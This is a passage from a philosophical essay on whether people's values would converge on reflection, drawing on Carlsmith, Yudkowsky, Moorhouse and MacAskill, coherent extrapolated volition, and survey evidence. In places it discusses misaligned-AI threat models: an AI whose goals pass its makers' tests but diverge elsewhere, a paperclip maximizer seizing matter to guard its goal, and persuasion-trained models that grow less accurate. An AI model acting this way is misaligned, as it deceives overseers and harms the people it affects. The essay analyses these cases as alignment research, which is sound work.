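*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes this work, noting that optimization remains useful when the goal has the heavier tail. For two people, then, a lot depends on whether the things both would find extraordinarily good are more extreme than the things only one would.

Recent work looks for conditions under which a wrong objective is bound to end badly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, establish conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective causes a catastrophe, even though simple or random behavior would be safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes instead. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider training that guarantees an agent's values pass some test of closeness to human values.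 They identify when an agent that passes the test could still push expected human value below a given level as its power grows. They favor designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which choose at random among the better options instead of taking the best one.

These theorems are all conditional, and none establishes that the differences between two people meet its conditions. They do show that, for premise 2 to hold, the difference in values that ruins a future must be large in the extreme cases that optimization reaches, though it can be tiny or invisible in every familiar case.

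### Which differences separate people

A lot of everyday disagreement is about how much weight to give shared values. One person cares more about liberty and another more about equality, but both want some of each. Moderate differences in weight lead to only small losses, even when every ingredient is indispensable. If Ann's score is $x^{0.6}y^{0.4}$ and Ben's is $x^{0.4}y^{0.6}$, Ben's ideal division of resources between $x$ and $y$ gives Ann 92% of her best score. Larger differences in weight lead to larger losses. If their scores were $x + 0.5y$ and $0.5x + y$, Ben's ideal division would give Ann only half of her best score.

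Some people's values seem to lack an ingredient that others consider indispensable. Carlsmith's friends who would be content with experience machines are an example, if they would still be content on reflection. He also knows people sympathetic to illusionism, roughly the view that consciousness as we usually conceive of it is an illusion, who see a much weaker tie between consciousness and moral importance than Yudkowsky does. He considers that view more fringe.

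Selfishness is a more common reason for someone's values to leave something out. In Carlsmith's example, Bob wants good things for himself and Sally wants them for herself. If Bob is a complete egoist, he gives Sally's welfare no weight, and an all-powerful Bob would devote no resources to it.

People might also share an ideal in outline but disagree about its details. Some classical utilitarians imagine filling the universe with "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most happiness for the resources it uses. Carlsmith asks what would stop them from splitting, on reflection, into groups with slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure. One group would want hedonium-1 and another hedonium-2, and each might regard the other's universe as no better than one full of paperclips.

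Whether a small difference in values is enough to ruin a future depends on how quickly value falls off around an ideal. Suppose pleasures vary along a single dimension, and Ann's score for a pleasure at distance $d$ from her ideal is $\exp(-d^2/2w^2)$, where $w$ measures how tolerant she is. If Ben's ideal pleasure is $0.1w$ away from hers, she scores his universe at 0.995. If it is $3w$ away, she scores it at about 0.01. Near the top of a smooth peak like this one, small differences reduce the score very little, so the hedonium example works only if the peak is very narrow or the conceptions of pleasure are further apart than "slightly different" suggests. Nobody knows how narrow the peak is, though Yudkowsky's remark about mutated happiness amounts to a guess that it is very narrow.

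### How narrow the target is

Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill wrote the essay *No Easy Eutopia* for MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). In it, they examine how easily a future could count as mostly great under plausible moral views. They score extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, much like the scale of relative value, and call a future "mostly-great" if it scores at least 0.5. A moral view is "fussy" if mostly-great futures would be very unlikely (less than 1%, say) when people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. Otherwise it is "easygoing".

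They expect fussiness partly because the value of a future may be the product of many factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In their example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021. If there are five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected product is about 0.03, and even a future at the 75th percentile scores only about 0.034.

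This model gives premise 2 some support that the earlier examples didn't. Suppose Ben's ideal future scores 0.9 for Ann on every factor. Its total score is 0.59 with five factors, but 0.12 with twenty. Nothing is missing from Ben's values, yet the small shortfalls multiply into a large one. This happens only if the factors are separate and Ben falls short on most of them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill list many issues on which a future could go wrong without its inhabitants noticing, including how to treat digital minds, who gets the resources of space, and how large the population should be. People today disagree about these, sometimes sharply. On the total view of population ethics, the best future might contain vast numbers of beings with comparatively low welfare. On a critical-level view, a life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds some positive threshold. Someone with this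 view might think a universe full of happy but very short lives is worse than an empty one. For that person, the total utilitarian's ideal could have a relative value below 0.

They then go through moral views according to how value depends on resources, and find that nearly all of them are fussy:

| View | What a mostly-great future requires |
|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to resources, without limit | Almost all reachable resources, in almost exactly the best use |
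| The value of the whole universe has an upper limit | The same in practice |
| The difference humanity makes has a low upper limit, and goods and bads count separately | Almost no bads at all |
| The difference humanity makes has a low upper limit, and bads are subtracted from goods first | Much less, so a wide range of futures will do |

On the unlimited view, even an ideal civilization that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill think resources must also go to the right use, because the value of different uses is heavy-tailed, with the very best far better than almost all the rest. They cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is some evidence that the best experiences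 are far better than the others. It is weaker evidence about hedonium-1 and hedonium-2, because respondents compared experiences within their own lives and didn't rate other people's ideals.

An upper limit on the value of the whole universe changes little, because humanity probably affects such a small part of the universe that value still increases almost linearly with the good humanity adds.

Whether a low limit on the difference humanity makes is more forgiving depends on how goods and bads are combined. A good civilization around a single star might get halfway to the limit. If goods and bads count separately and symmetrically, one star's worth of bads also goes halfway to the limit on badness, and that would be enough to stop a civilization spread across $10^{22}$ stars from being mostly great. Subtracting bads from goods before applying the limit avoids this problem, but it has an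 odd result. When the two are almost balanced across millions of galaxies, a tiny change can turn a future as bad as extinction into a nearly ideal one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this view implausible, partly for that reason.

If "No Easy Eutopia" is right, most people's values are fussy, and someone else's ideal future could disappoint me in many ways. But the paper defines fussiness by how often a civilization would hit the target without seriously aiming at it, and a person whose values are close to mine would be aiming at something close to my target. Very few ways of shaping metal make a heavier-than-air flying machine, to use the paper's example, but engineers build them anyway. An agent with unrelated values is very unlikely to hit a narrow target by accident, but an agent with similar values might still come close. How close depends on whether the two people want the same thing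 from most of the resources. Also, any future that scores below 0.5 misses the mostly-great mark, and one that scores 0.4 is still much better than a future full of paperclips.

### Saturation

One reply to premise 2 is that human values saturate, meaning that limited resources nearly satisfy them. Saturation could help if it applied to my values or Ben's.

If my values saturate, a small share of the universe may be enough for me. Suppose the relative value of a share $r$ is about $r/(r + 0.001)$. If Ben spends 1% of all resources on things I value, I get about 91% of the maximum value. If my values were linear, I would get 1%. Whether my values saturate therefore greatly affects how I should feel about sharing a universe with people who have other priorities.

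But saturation helps only if Ben devotes some resources to what I value. If his values lack an ingredient I consider indispensable, he devotes nothing to it, and my score is 0 however easily I am satisfied. Saturation therefore helps much more with differences in weight than with missing ingredients. It can also make me more sensitive to whatever I regard as bad in Ben's future, as with the $10^{22}$ stars, because once the value of the good things has nearly reached its limit, adding more of them can't make up for the bad.

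Ben's selfishness might be less of a problem if his selfish values saturate. A few star systems might give him everything he wants for himself, his family and his friends, leaving his impartial values to decide what happens to the rest of the universe. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis. He also asks whether an AI's values could be made to saturate too, if saturation helps so much.

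An AI could also have diminishing returns on what it values. For example, an AI that wants paperclips might be almost fully satisfied once it has turned 1% of all matter into them. If it cares about nothing else, it has no reason to spend the other 99% on anything I value, and it might use that matter to guard its paperclips against ever more remote threats. If it also cares slightly about people, that concern could determine how it uses most of the universe. Similarly, once Ben's selfish wishes are satisfied, what he does with everything else is good for me only if his impartial values overlap with mine.

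## Whether people's values would converge on reflection

Premise 3 of the argument is that other people's values on reflection will differ from mine at least slightly. One could reject this premise by appealing to convergence, the idea that most people would arrive at the same or nearly the same values if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Nothing in the definition of reflection guarantees convergence, so whether it would happen is an empirical question. The hypothesis is convenient because it would exempt other people from the argument without exempting AIs.

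The hypothesis that people's values would converge on reflection doesn't have to be exactly true to be useful, because moderate differences in how people weigh shared values do little damage. It would still be useful if, after reflection, few people left out something others consider indispensable or wanted incompatible things from most of the universe.

### Shared genes and brains

Two people have far more in common than a person and an AI do, because they have similar bodies, genes and brains, and both were raised by other humans. *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, 1990) argues that human nature is universal even though every person is genetically unique. A complex adaptation, such as the eye, needs many genes working together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If people carried different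 sets of genes for different complex adaptations, their children would inherit useless mixtures.

*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that natural selection can build complex machinery only from genes that nearly everyone already has. If an adaptation needs six genes and a tenth of the population carries each one, only one person in a million has the full set. Birds therefore vary in small details, such as how smooth their feathers are, but they all have wings.

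Yudkowsky applies this to the brain. People in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and they show these emotions with the same facial expressions. They also tell stories, make promises and get jealous. He allows one exception, for traits where natural selection has pushed men and women in opposite directions. If sympathy and boredom are also complex adaptations, almost everyone has them. He thinks they are among the things whose loss would damage the future most.

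Readers of the essay objected that natural selection can preserve variety. Some genes, for example, are useful only while rare, so they neither spread to everyone nor die out. Another reader pointed out that what all humans share can't settle a moral dispute between two people, because both already have it. That reader guessed that Yudkowsky was preparing to argue for a morality common to all humans, but Yudkowsky replied that this wasn't the essay's purpose.

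The genetic argument is also about which parts people have, and it allows those parts to differ in strength. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, thinks such differences are enough to prevent convergence (*Valence & Normativity*, 2023). He traces all human motivation to innate drives, circuits the genome builds to mark some things as good and others as bad. He accepts that almost everyone has the same kinds of drives, but says some people feel compassion, the desire for revenge, or the drive to be liked or admired much more acutely than others. Moral questions often set these drives against each other, so he guesses that reflection would lead to importantly different values "broadly across the population", and not only among unusual people such as psychopaths.

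Reflection may turn small differences in how strongly people hold their values into large ones. Suppose Ann cares slightly more about contact with reality than about happiness, and Ben slightly less. If they both decide that a consistent person should have only one ultimate value, and drop the weaker one, Ann will stop valuing happiness for its own sake and Ben will stop valuing contact with reality for its own sake. According to Byrnes, this could happen because once someone starts to like a way of thinking, such as trusting simple principles over gut feelings, that preference changes how they reflect from then on. Ann and Ben would end up much closer if they were in the habit of keeping many values and balancing them. So for people's values to converge, their preferences about how to reflect would have to converge too.

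### Disagreements that rest on mistakes

A lot of moral disagreement is really disagreement about facts. Two people may argue over whether to legalize euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and they would agree if they knew what would happen.

In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people can also be wrong about their own values in less obvious ways. He imagines Bob, who believes abortion is wrong. Bob may think that fetuses are aware of the outside world, which is a simple factual mistake. He may have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness. He may have rejected his Christian upbringing as a guide to morality without noticing that it still affects his judgment. Or he may believe that God decides what is right, and losing that belief could change many of his moral opinions at once. For Yudkowsky, Bob's morality is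 whatever his present mind would work out after correcting such errors. Bob can't simply read off the result, just as a programmer can't see the output of a long calculation by looking at the code.

On Yudkowsky's account, when Sally tells Bob that abortion is permissible, she is reporting more than her own values. She expects that most humans would agree with her if they knew the same facts and heard the same arguments. Bob expects the opposite, so at least one of them is mistaken. Yudkowsky contrasts them with a paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer, which have no disagreement to settle because they have different goals. He writes that telling another human "we are only different optimization processes" is extreme, and that people should reserve the statement for paperclip maximizers. He suggests that even a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with other humans if the psychopath,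 fully informed, would take a pill that cured the condition.

This is good advice for an argument, since people who give up on persuasion too early will miss whatever agreement was available, but it is weaker as a prediction. Yudkowsky has Bob admit that he and Sally might have differences that no argument could resolve, and he concedes that some psychopaths might refuse the pill. One reader replied that plenty of ordinary people would take a pill that turned them *into* psychopaths if the social consequences were small. Another had talked at length with people whose premises were so different that both sides gave up. The second reader's highest goal was their own happiness, which made it hard to argue with a sincere altruist. Byrnes considers the end of Yudkowsky's essay too optimistic.

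Reflection that corrects mistakes will bring people closer where the mistakes kept them apart, but it can also expose disagreements that the mistakes hid. For example, a hedonist and a devout believer may support the same hospital, the believer because they think God commands charity. If the believer loses that faith, the two might agree more than before, or they might discover that they had supported the same policies only because of the believer's religion.

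### What CEV does when people disagree

Yudkowsky's proposal for a powerful AI, coherent extrapolated volition, relies on people agreeing about something. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asks the AI to act on what people would wish if they "had grown up farther together", so it imagines them reflecting in each other's company. But he doesn't take agreement for granted, and he names three things that can go wrong when the AI works out what a person would want:

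- **Spread** means that the result is unpredictable. A person might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute.
- **Muddle** means that the result is inconsistent, as when someone would reject the banana if they got it and complain if they didn't.
- **Distance** measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person now.

The AI acts where many people's wishes strongly agree, without much spread or muddle, and where others don't strongly object. A clear and strong preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. It also takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with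 cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic, the AI should leave the matter open, ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Later in the same paper, he had second thoughts about building the rules on agreement into the starting design, because they could make it too hard for people to replace the design with a better one.

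A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives an example. If people agree that they don't want to become paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them from paperclip maximizers and leave the choice of toppings to them. According to the same account, it is unlikely that every human embodies the same implicit moral questions, so two people may expect their idealized wishes to conflict. They might still both support CEV, as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to settle it by experiment.

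Disagreement about pizza toppings is very mild, because people can each eat what they like and nobody thinks the wrong topping makes a life worthless. If idealized people disagreed about what to do with most galaxies, CEV might prevent the futures everyone dreads and leave the use of those galaxies undecided. That would be far better for people alive now than paperclips, but premise 3 would still be true.

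*CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a 2014 post, argues that the further an AI extrapolates people's wishes, the harder it becomes to find agreement. People think more alike about concrete, nearby choices than about distant, abstract ones, and the question of who they wish they were is very abstract. The post suggests combining people's wishes before extrapolating them, which would help with agreement but would also combine the factual errors that extrapolation is supposed to remove. Byrnes suspects that the procedure is ill-defined and that many equally plausible versions of CEV would give importantly different answers.

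### The transit map

*Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* argues that reflection reveals agreement that mistakes had hidden. Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) gives a reason to expect reflection to reveal hidden disagreement instead. He argues that concepts can agree in ordinary cases and diverge in extreme ones, much as correlated measurements do. People learn the word "happiness" from cases like an unhappy prisoner and a happy millionaire. One person may learn to apply it to a good quality of life and another to pleasant emotions, and they will rarely notice the difference in ordinary life.

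Alexander thinks moral systems work like this too. He compares them to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area. From Balboa Park to West Oakland, all the lines go to the same places, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarianism, religious morality and deontology (the view that morality consists of rules or duties) all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But they diverge at the extremes, where he jokes that utilitarians should fill the universe with rats on heroin, believers should spend all their time singing praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and deontologists should become libertarians.

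On this picture, agreement on ordinary cases is weak evidence of convergence. Even Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who is generally pessimistic about human agreement, accepts in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) that most people in most cultures consider murder worse than assault, assault worse than theft, and theft worse than voluntary trade. But any moral system that people could live by would have to get these cases roughly right, so the ranking doesn't show which moral system a person holds.

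Alexander's train lines represent moral theories, though, and people can abandon a theory if they dislike where it leads. A utilitarian who sees that the theory leads to rats on heroin may decide that there is something wrong with utilitarianism. One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that people's theories are mostly rationalizations of their gut reactions, which vary less than the theories do. A person who gained enormous power might then change the theory to fit the reactions. This is a good reply where people share a reaction to the extreme case, but it helps less with choosing between two kinds of bliss that nobody has felt, because there are no gut reactions to go by.

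Some people also follow their moral principles to extreme conclusions. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, so their ideal future is full of bliss. Negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering, and their ideal future is empty. Carlsmith points out that the two groups nonetheless think in similar ways and even belong to the same blogging communities.

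The strict negative utilitarian can't be placed on the scale of relative value. A lifeless universe of paperclips contains no suffering, so by her values nothing could be better. Her best future and the paperclip future get the same score, and the formula for relative value divides by zero. A classical utilitarian would score her empty universe at 0. She would accept his universe of bliss as long as nobody in it suffered, so the two could settle on it without her losing anything. But if that much bliss always came with some suffering, she would prefer the paperclips.

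### Selfish and partial values

Many people care most about themselves, their families and their communities. These values refer to the person who holds them, so they differ between people however similar their minds are. If reflection turned Bob and Sally into exact psychological copies, each wanting above all to be happy, Bob would still want his own happiness and Sally hers. Learning more facts wouldn't remove this difference, because they already agree on the facts.

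In Miller's example, a household robot serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Their interests partly overlap and partly conflict, and he expects the same of every group from platoons to nations. Evolutionary theory predicts this because relatives share only some of their genes. Although evolution gave everyone the capacity for love, it also led them to love different people.

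A commenter replied to Miller that the world could improve in ways that would please almost everyone, such as saving people dying of cancer. Miller doubted that even this would please almost everyone, because many people consider mortality natural and good. The commenter's point is still important, but it concerns whether everyone can get some of what they want, which doesn't require their values to converge.

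Reflection might make people less partial to themselves and those close to them. Some people who think carefully about why their own suffering matters conclude that a stranger's matters just as much. But others conclude that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and see no error in this. Carlsmith treats the claim that partiality would fade as another convenient hypothesis.

Great wealth might have a similar effect even if people's values stayed the same, provided that their selfish wishes could be largely satisfied. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to "No Easy Eutopia", Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that the wishes whose returns diminish most slowly will probably determine how people use most of the cosmos, but they doubt that these wishes have to be altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies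 for their own sake, or want more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has.

They also offer some rough evidence from the very rich. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of that income. This suggests that a billion dollars isn't enough to make most people's selfish wishes irrelevant. But much of this wealth consists of companies that the owners want to control, and some owners plan to give more later or when they die. Extrapolating from billionaires to people who own star systems is hard.

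### Why present agreement may not last

People with very different worldviews value health, wealth and freedom. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this agreement probably won't last, because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. For example, someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want will both support better hospitals. But once everyone is healthy and rich, the first may favor a life of nearly undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any desires left to satisfy, which the second might find worse than an ordinary life today.

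People also have strong reasons to conform. Unusual moral views attract disapproval and make it harder to trade and cooperate, and outward conformity can change what people believe over time. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US government put heavy pressure on the church to end it. In 1890 the church's president announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If part of today's moral agreement comes from pressure to conform, that agreement could weaken among people who no longer need each other's approval.

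Moorhouse and MacAskill's other main reason is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten meters will still be close together, whichever way they go. If they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will take them far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as an "at least partially random walk", and technology could make the walk longer. Some people might stay human while others upload their minds and redesign them, and different people might take advice from AIs with different training and personalities.

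How far apart people end up after reflection depends on whether anything pulls their views back together. Suppose a person's view is a point on a line, and each period of reflection moves it a random distance with a standard deviation of 1. Two people who start with the same view and reflect independently will typically be $\sqrt{2n}$ apart after $n$ periods. Now suppose each period also closes 1% of the gap between the person's view and some conclusion that attracts everyone.

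| Periods of reflection | Typical distance with no pull | Typical distance with a 1% pull |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 14 | 9.3 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 10 |

The distance stops growing at about 10 with the pull, but grows forever without it. After ten periods, an observer could hardly tell the two cases apart, so it is hard to learn about very long reflections by watching short ones. Byrnes's view corresponds to a third case, in which people's different innate drives pull them toward different points. People would typically end up at least as far apart as those points.

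Over the last few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, extended rights to women and adopted democracy, or at least claimed to. These changes might be evidence that values tend to converge, but Moorhouse and MacAskill give several other explanations. One set of values may have spread because the societies that held it won wars and industrialized first. Or industrial economies may favor liberal values, in which case the trend could end once human labor has no economic value. Global trade may also reward conformity. Byrnes worries that values change across generations in something closer to a random walk, and that the changes feel like progress only because each generation judges the past by its own values.

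They also question whether the mechanism behind past progress would continue to work. Oppressed groups often won their rights by protesting and persuading others. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't protest or persuade anyone. Neither could digital minds designed to enjoy servitude. A reflective person might still come to care about such beings, but nobody would be pressuring them to do so.

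### What superintelligent advice could settle

If moral questions are too difficult for human brains, better thinkers might resolve them. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. They expect superintelligent AI to settle many factual disputes and to point out reasoning errors that people would recognize once shown. Each person could also run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years, with different starting points and methods.

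Simulating people's reflection would make it possible to test whether their values would converge. If nearly all of the simulations arrived at the same values, people would have a strong reason to expect convergence. If they didn't, people would at least learn which differences remained. Better advice wouldn't by itself make the results agree, because two people could reason without error from different starting points and still disagree.

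Many people might not want the advice. Politicians usually choose advisors who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their goals rather than whether the goals are right. People might likewise ask an AI to reflect only within the limits of their religion, or to give special weight to the interests of biological humans. In another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, someone buying a birthday present for their partner might conclude, after countless years of reflection, that their partner's interests deserve no special weight and that the money should go elsewhere, but few people would return the present for that reason.

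Even if an idealized self tried to explain its reasons, arguments that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them in an afternoon. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the attempt to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. They suspect that most people today would find open-ended moral reflection senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or see the self it produced as alien.

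Premise 3 is about what people would value on reflection, so it could be false even if nobody reflected. But Premise 1 is that agents optimizing for their values on reflection will shape the future. If powerful people instead act on the values they already have, convergence among their idealized values won't help much.

Society's values could also become more uniform without anyone changing their mind. People who care about the distant future may save more and have more children, so people with their values could gradually come to control most resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that this process selects for patience, and a patient person can be selfish or fanatical. The process also takes time, and people with other values might make the important decisions first.

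### Evidence from surveys and experiments

Nobody has observed reflection lasting even a thousand years, but professional philosophers have spent much of their lives thinking about ethics and related questions. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), by David Bourget and David Chalmers, reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers survey, to which 1,785 of the 7,685 invited philosophers responded. On normative ethics, 32% accepted or leaned toward deontology, 31% toward consequentialism (the view that only outcomes matter) and 37% toward virtue ethics, which focuses on good character. Respondents could choose more than one.

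Philosophers agreed much more about the experience machine. Only 13% accepted or leaned toward entering it, and 77% were against. If that minority would make the same choice for whole galaxies, they might be content with a future that Yudkowsky considers worthless. But the question was about their own lives, and someone might enter the machine without wanting everyone else to.

The survey shows that large disagreements about moral theory remain after a career of reflection, even though these philosophers had much the same books and arguments available to them. Because it was taken at a single time, it can't show whether reflection brought them closer together or moved them apart. Bostrom's comparison suggests one reason not to extrapolate too confidently, since humans may be bad at philosophy in ways that superintelligent help could fix.

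Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophical training makes moral judgments more stable. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave philosophers, other academics and non-academics moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterward, such as the doctrine of double effect, which says that causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong.

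A follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested philosophers and other academics on trolley problems, in which someone can kill one person to save several, and on a choice between two responses to an epidemic, with the outcomes described either as lives saved or as deaths. Philosophers were no less sensitive to wording and order than other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to think about other versions of the case didn't reduce the effects. Participants who reported expertise on the issues were no less affected.

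In the random-walk model, these experiments measure how noisy individual steps are. Much of that noise could cancel out in a longer reflection, because someone who thought for a century would meet the cases in many orders. The effect on principles is more troubling, because a principle someone adopts early can influence how they judge later cases. Path dependence can arise this way even among experts. The experiments don't show whether a common pull would eventually correct it.

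Moral arguments can change people's minds. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. The students read an article, attended a 50-minute discussion, and could also watch a video. Afterward, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Campus receipts for 495 of the students showed that the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

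The students heard much the same case, and many of them moved toward the view it favored. We would expect this if reflection led people toward the same values, but the teachers had chosen which case to present. A class that read only defenses of meat eating might have moved the other way. To distinguish insight from persuasion, an experiment would have to expose people to the best arguments on every side and continue until new arguments stopped changing their minds.

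Deliberative polls come closer to this. Organizers recruit a representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. In September 2019, *America in One Room* brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group answered the same questions without attending. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin et al., 2021) found that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and liked each other more afterward. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to enter legally fell from about 80% to 40%.

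This is some of the best evidence that disagreement can shrink when people learn more and talk to each other, and it supports the part of CEV that has people grow up together. But the voters were discussing policies, so many may have changed their minds about consequences without changing their ultimate values. Everyone also got the same materials and had to get along with their group for several days, so some of the agreement may have come from social pressure. In Alexander's terms, immigration policy is probably still on the shared part of the map.

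Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, trained an AI system to write statements that a divided group could endorse. Participants gave their opinions on social and political questions, criticized a draft statement, and received a revised one. Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and groups often moved toward a shared position. Because the system was designed to find common ground, the results are better evidence that people can find wording and policies they all accept than that their values would match if they reflected separately.

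An AI advisor could also lead people to whatever conclusion its makers chose. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. If everyone relied on the same advisor, their views might converge for reasons that had little to do with their values, while choosing different advisors could drive them further apart, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect.

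Studies of whole societies cover longer periods. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite the World Values Survey, which has run since 1981, as evidence that countries generally shift toward secular values and self-expression as they grow richer. In *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analyzed the survey's data from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022, and found that countries' values had grown further apart. The gap widened most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, but neighboring countries became more alike.

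These findings can both be true. If every country's values move in the same direction but some move faster, the gap between them grows until the slower ones begin to catch up. The data are also consistent with regions moving toward different values, and forty years is too short to tell which is happening. The surveys record what people value but not why their values changed, so they can't separate the effects of reflection from those of wealth, religion and politics.

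## What the argument owes to moral anti-realism

Moral anti-realism supports both premise 3 and the fear of misaligned AI, since it implies that there are no moral facts for people or paperclippers to discover. Anyone who uses it to explain why an AI's values would end up far from ours has to explain why people's values wouldn't also end up far from each other's.

### Beliefs, goals and fixpoints

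Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published by MIRI, the institute he founded, lists reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that training pushes an AI toward a single set of answers to questions such as what its surroundings are like and what effects its actions will have, because wrong answers lead to failed predictions. In his view, nothing similar corrects an AI's goals if they match its makers' goals in every case tested but differ elsewhere. The AI still predicts accurately and passes the tests, so no error reveals the difference.

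Yudkowsky's evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for passing on their genes. The intelligence it produced works far outside the conditions it evolved in, well enough to put people on the Moon, but people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. He concludes that abilities carry over to new situations better than goals do. This is a single case, as he admits, and the minds that departed from their original objective were human.

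A toy model shows how reflection can have several of the "fixpoints" Yudkowsky describes. Suppose an agent gives kindness a weight of $w$ and efficiency a weight of $1-w$, and each round of reflection replaces $w$ with

$$R(w) = \frac{w^2}{w^2 + (1-w)^2}$$

This rule strengthens whichever value is already stronger. Its fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. An agent that starts at 0.51 has a weight above 0.99 after seven rounds, while one that starts at 0.49 has a weight below 0.01. But agents that start much further apart, at 0.6 and 0.9, both end up at 1. If the rule used square roots instead of squares, every agent with some of each value would end up at 0.5.

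Whether two agents converge depends less on how far apart they start than on whether they reflect in the same way and whether a dividing line like the one at 0.5 lies between them.

### Tangled minds

*Niceness is unnatural* applies Soares's picture of tangled artificial minds to the hope that training will make an AI kind. Suppose an AI is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera, and it notices that distant people don't affect it the same way. It could resolve the inconsistency by becoming kind to everyone or by dropping its kindness. Another AI might be kind when it thinks about particular people but ruthless when it thinks about abstract game theory, and on reflection it might decide that the game theory is right.

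Soares compares the first AI to people who feel they must save a drowning child only in certain circumstances. Giovanni, with his expensive suit, is one of them, and he would resolve the inconsistency by deciding that his two cases differ. Someone else might start donating the money, and a third person might stop feeling obliged to save either child.

Soares also describes someone who enjoys sneering at people outside their group but has a slight doubt about it. On reflection, they may side with the doubt, even though the pleasure is much stronger. Other people read a few philosophy books and commit themselves to religion or nihilism, which Soares considers a naive mistake. If it is a mistake in reasoning, a superintelligent AI should be less likely to make it than a person. If it isn't, people with very similar minds can reach very different values through reflection.

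This is why Carlsmith asks which part of the story doesn't apply to humans, even if people start out closer to each other than to an AI.

One possible answer is that people resolve their conflicts in similar ways because their brains are similar. Soares thinks it plausible that people imagine other minds with the same machinery they use to understand their own, which would explain why imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI with a different design might respond to the same training without developing empathy. In the toy model, most people might start above the dividing line and most AIs below it. But real values have many parts, so there may be many dividing lines, and two people with similar brains could still fall on opposite sides of one.

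### Four metaethical possibilities

If moral realism is false, humans' idealized values might diverge from each other, or only from those of AIs. Which is true depends on which alternative to realism is correct and which kind of realism one has in mind.

| If this is true | Two people after reflection | A person and an AI after reflection |
|---|---|---|
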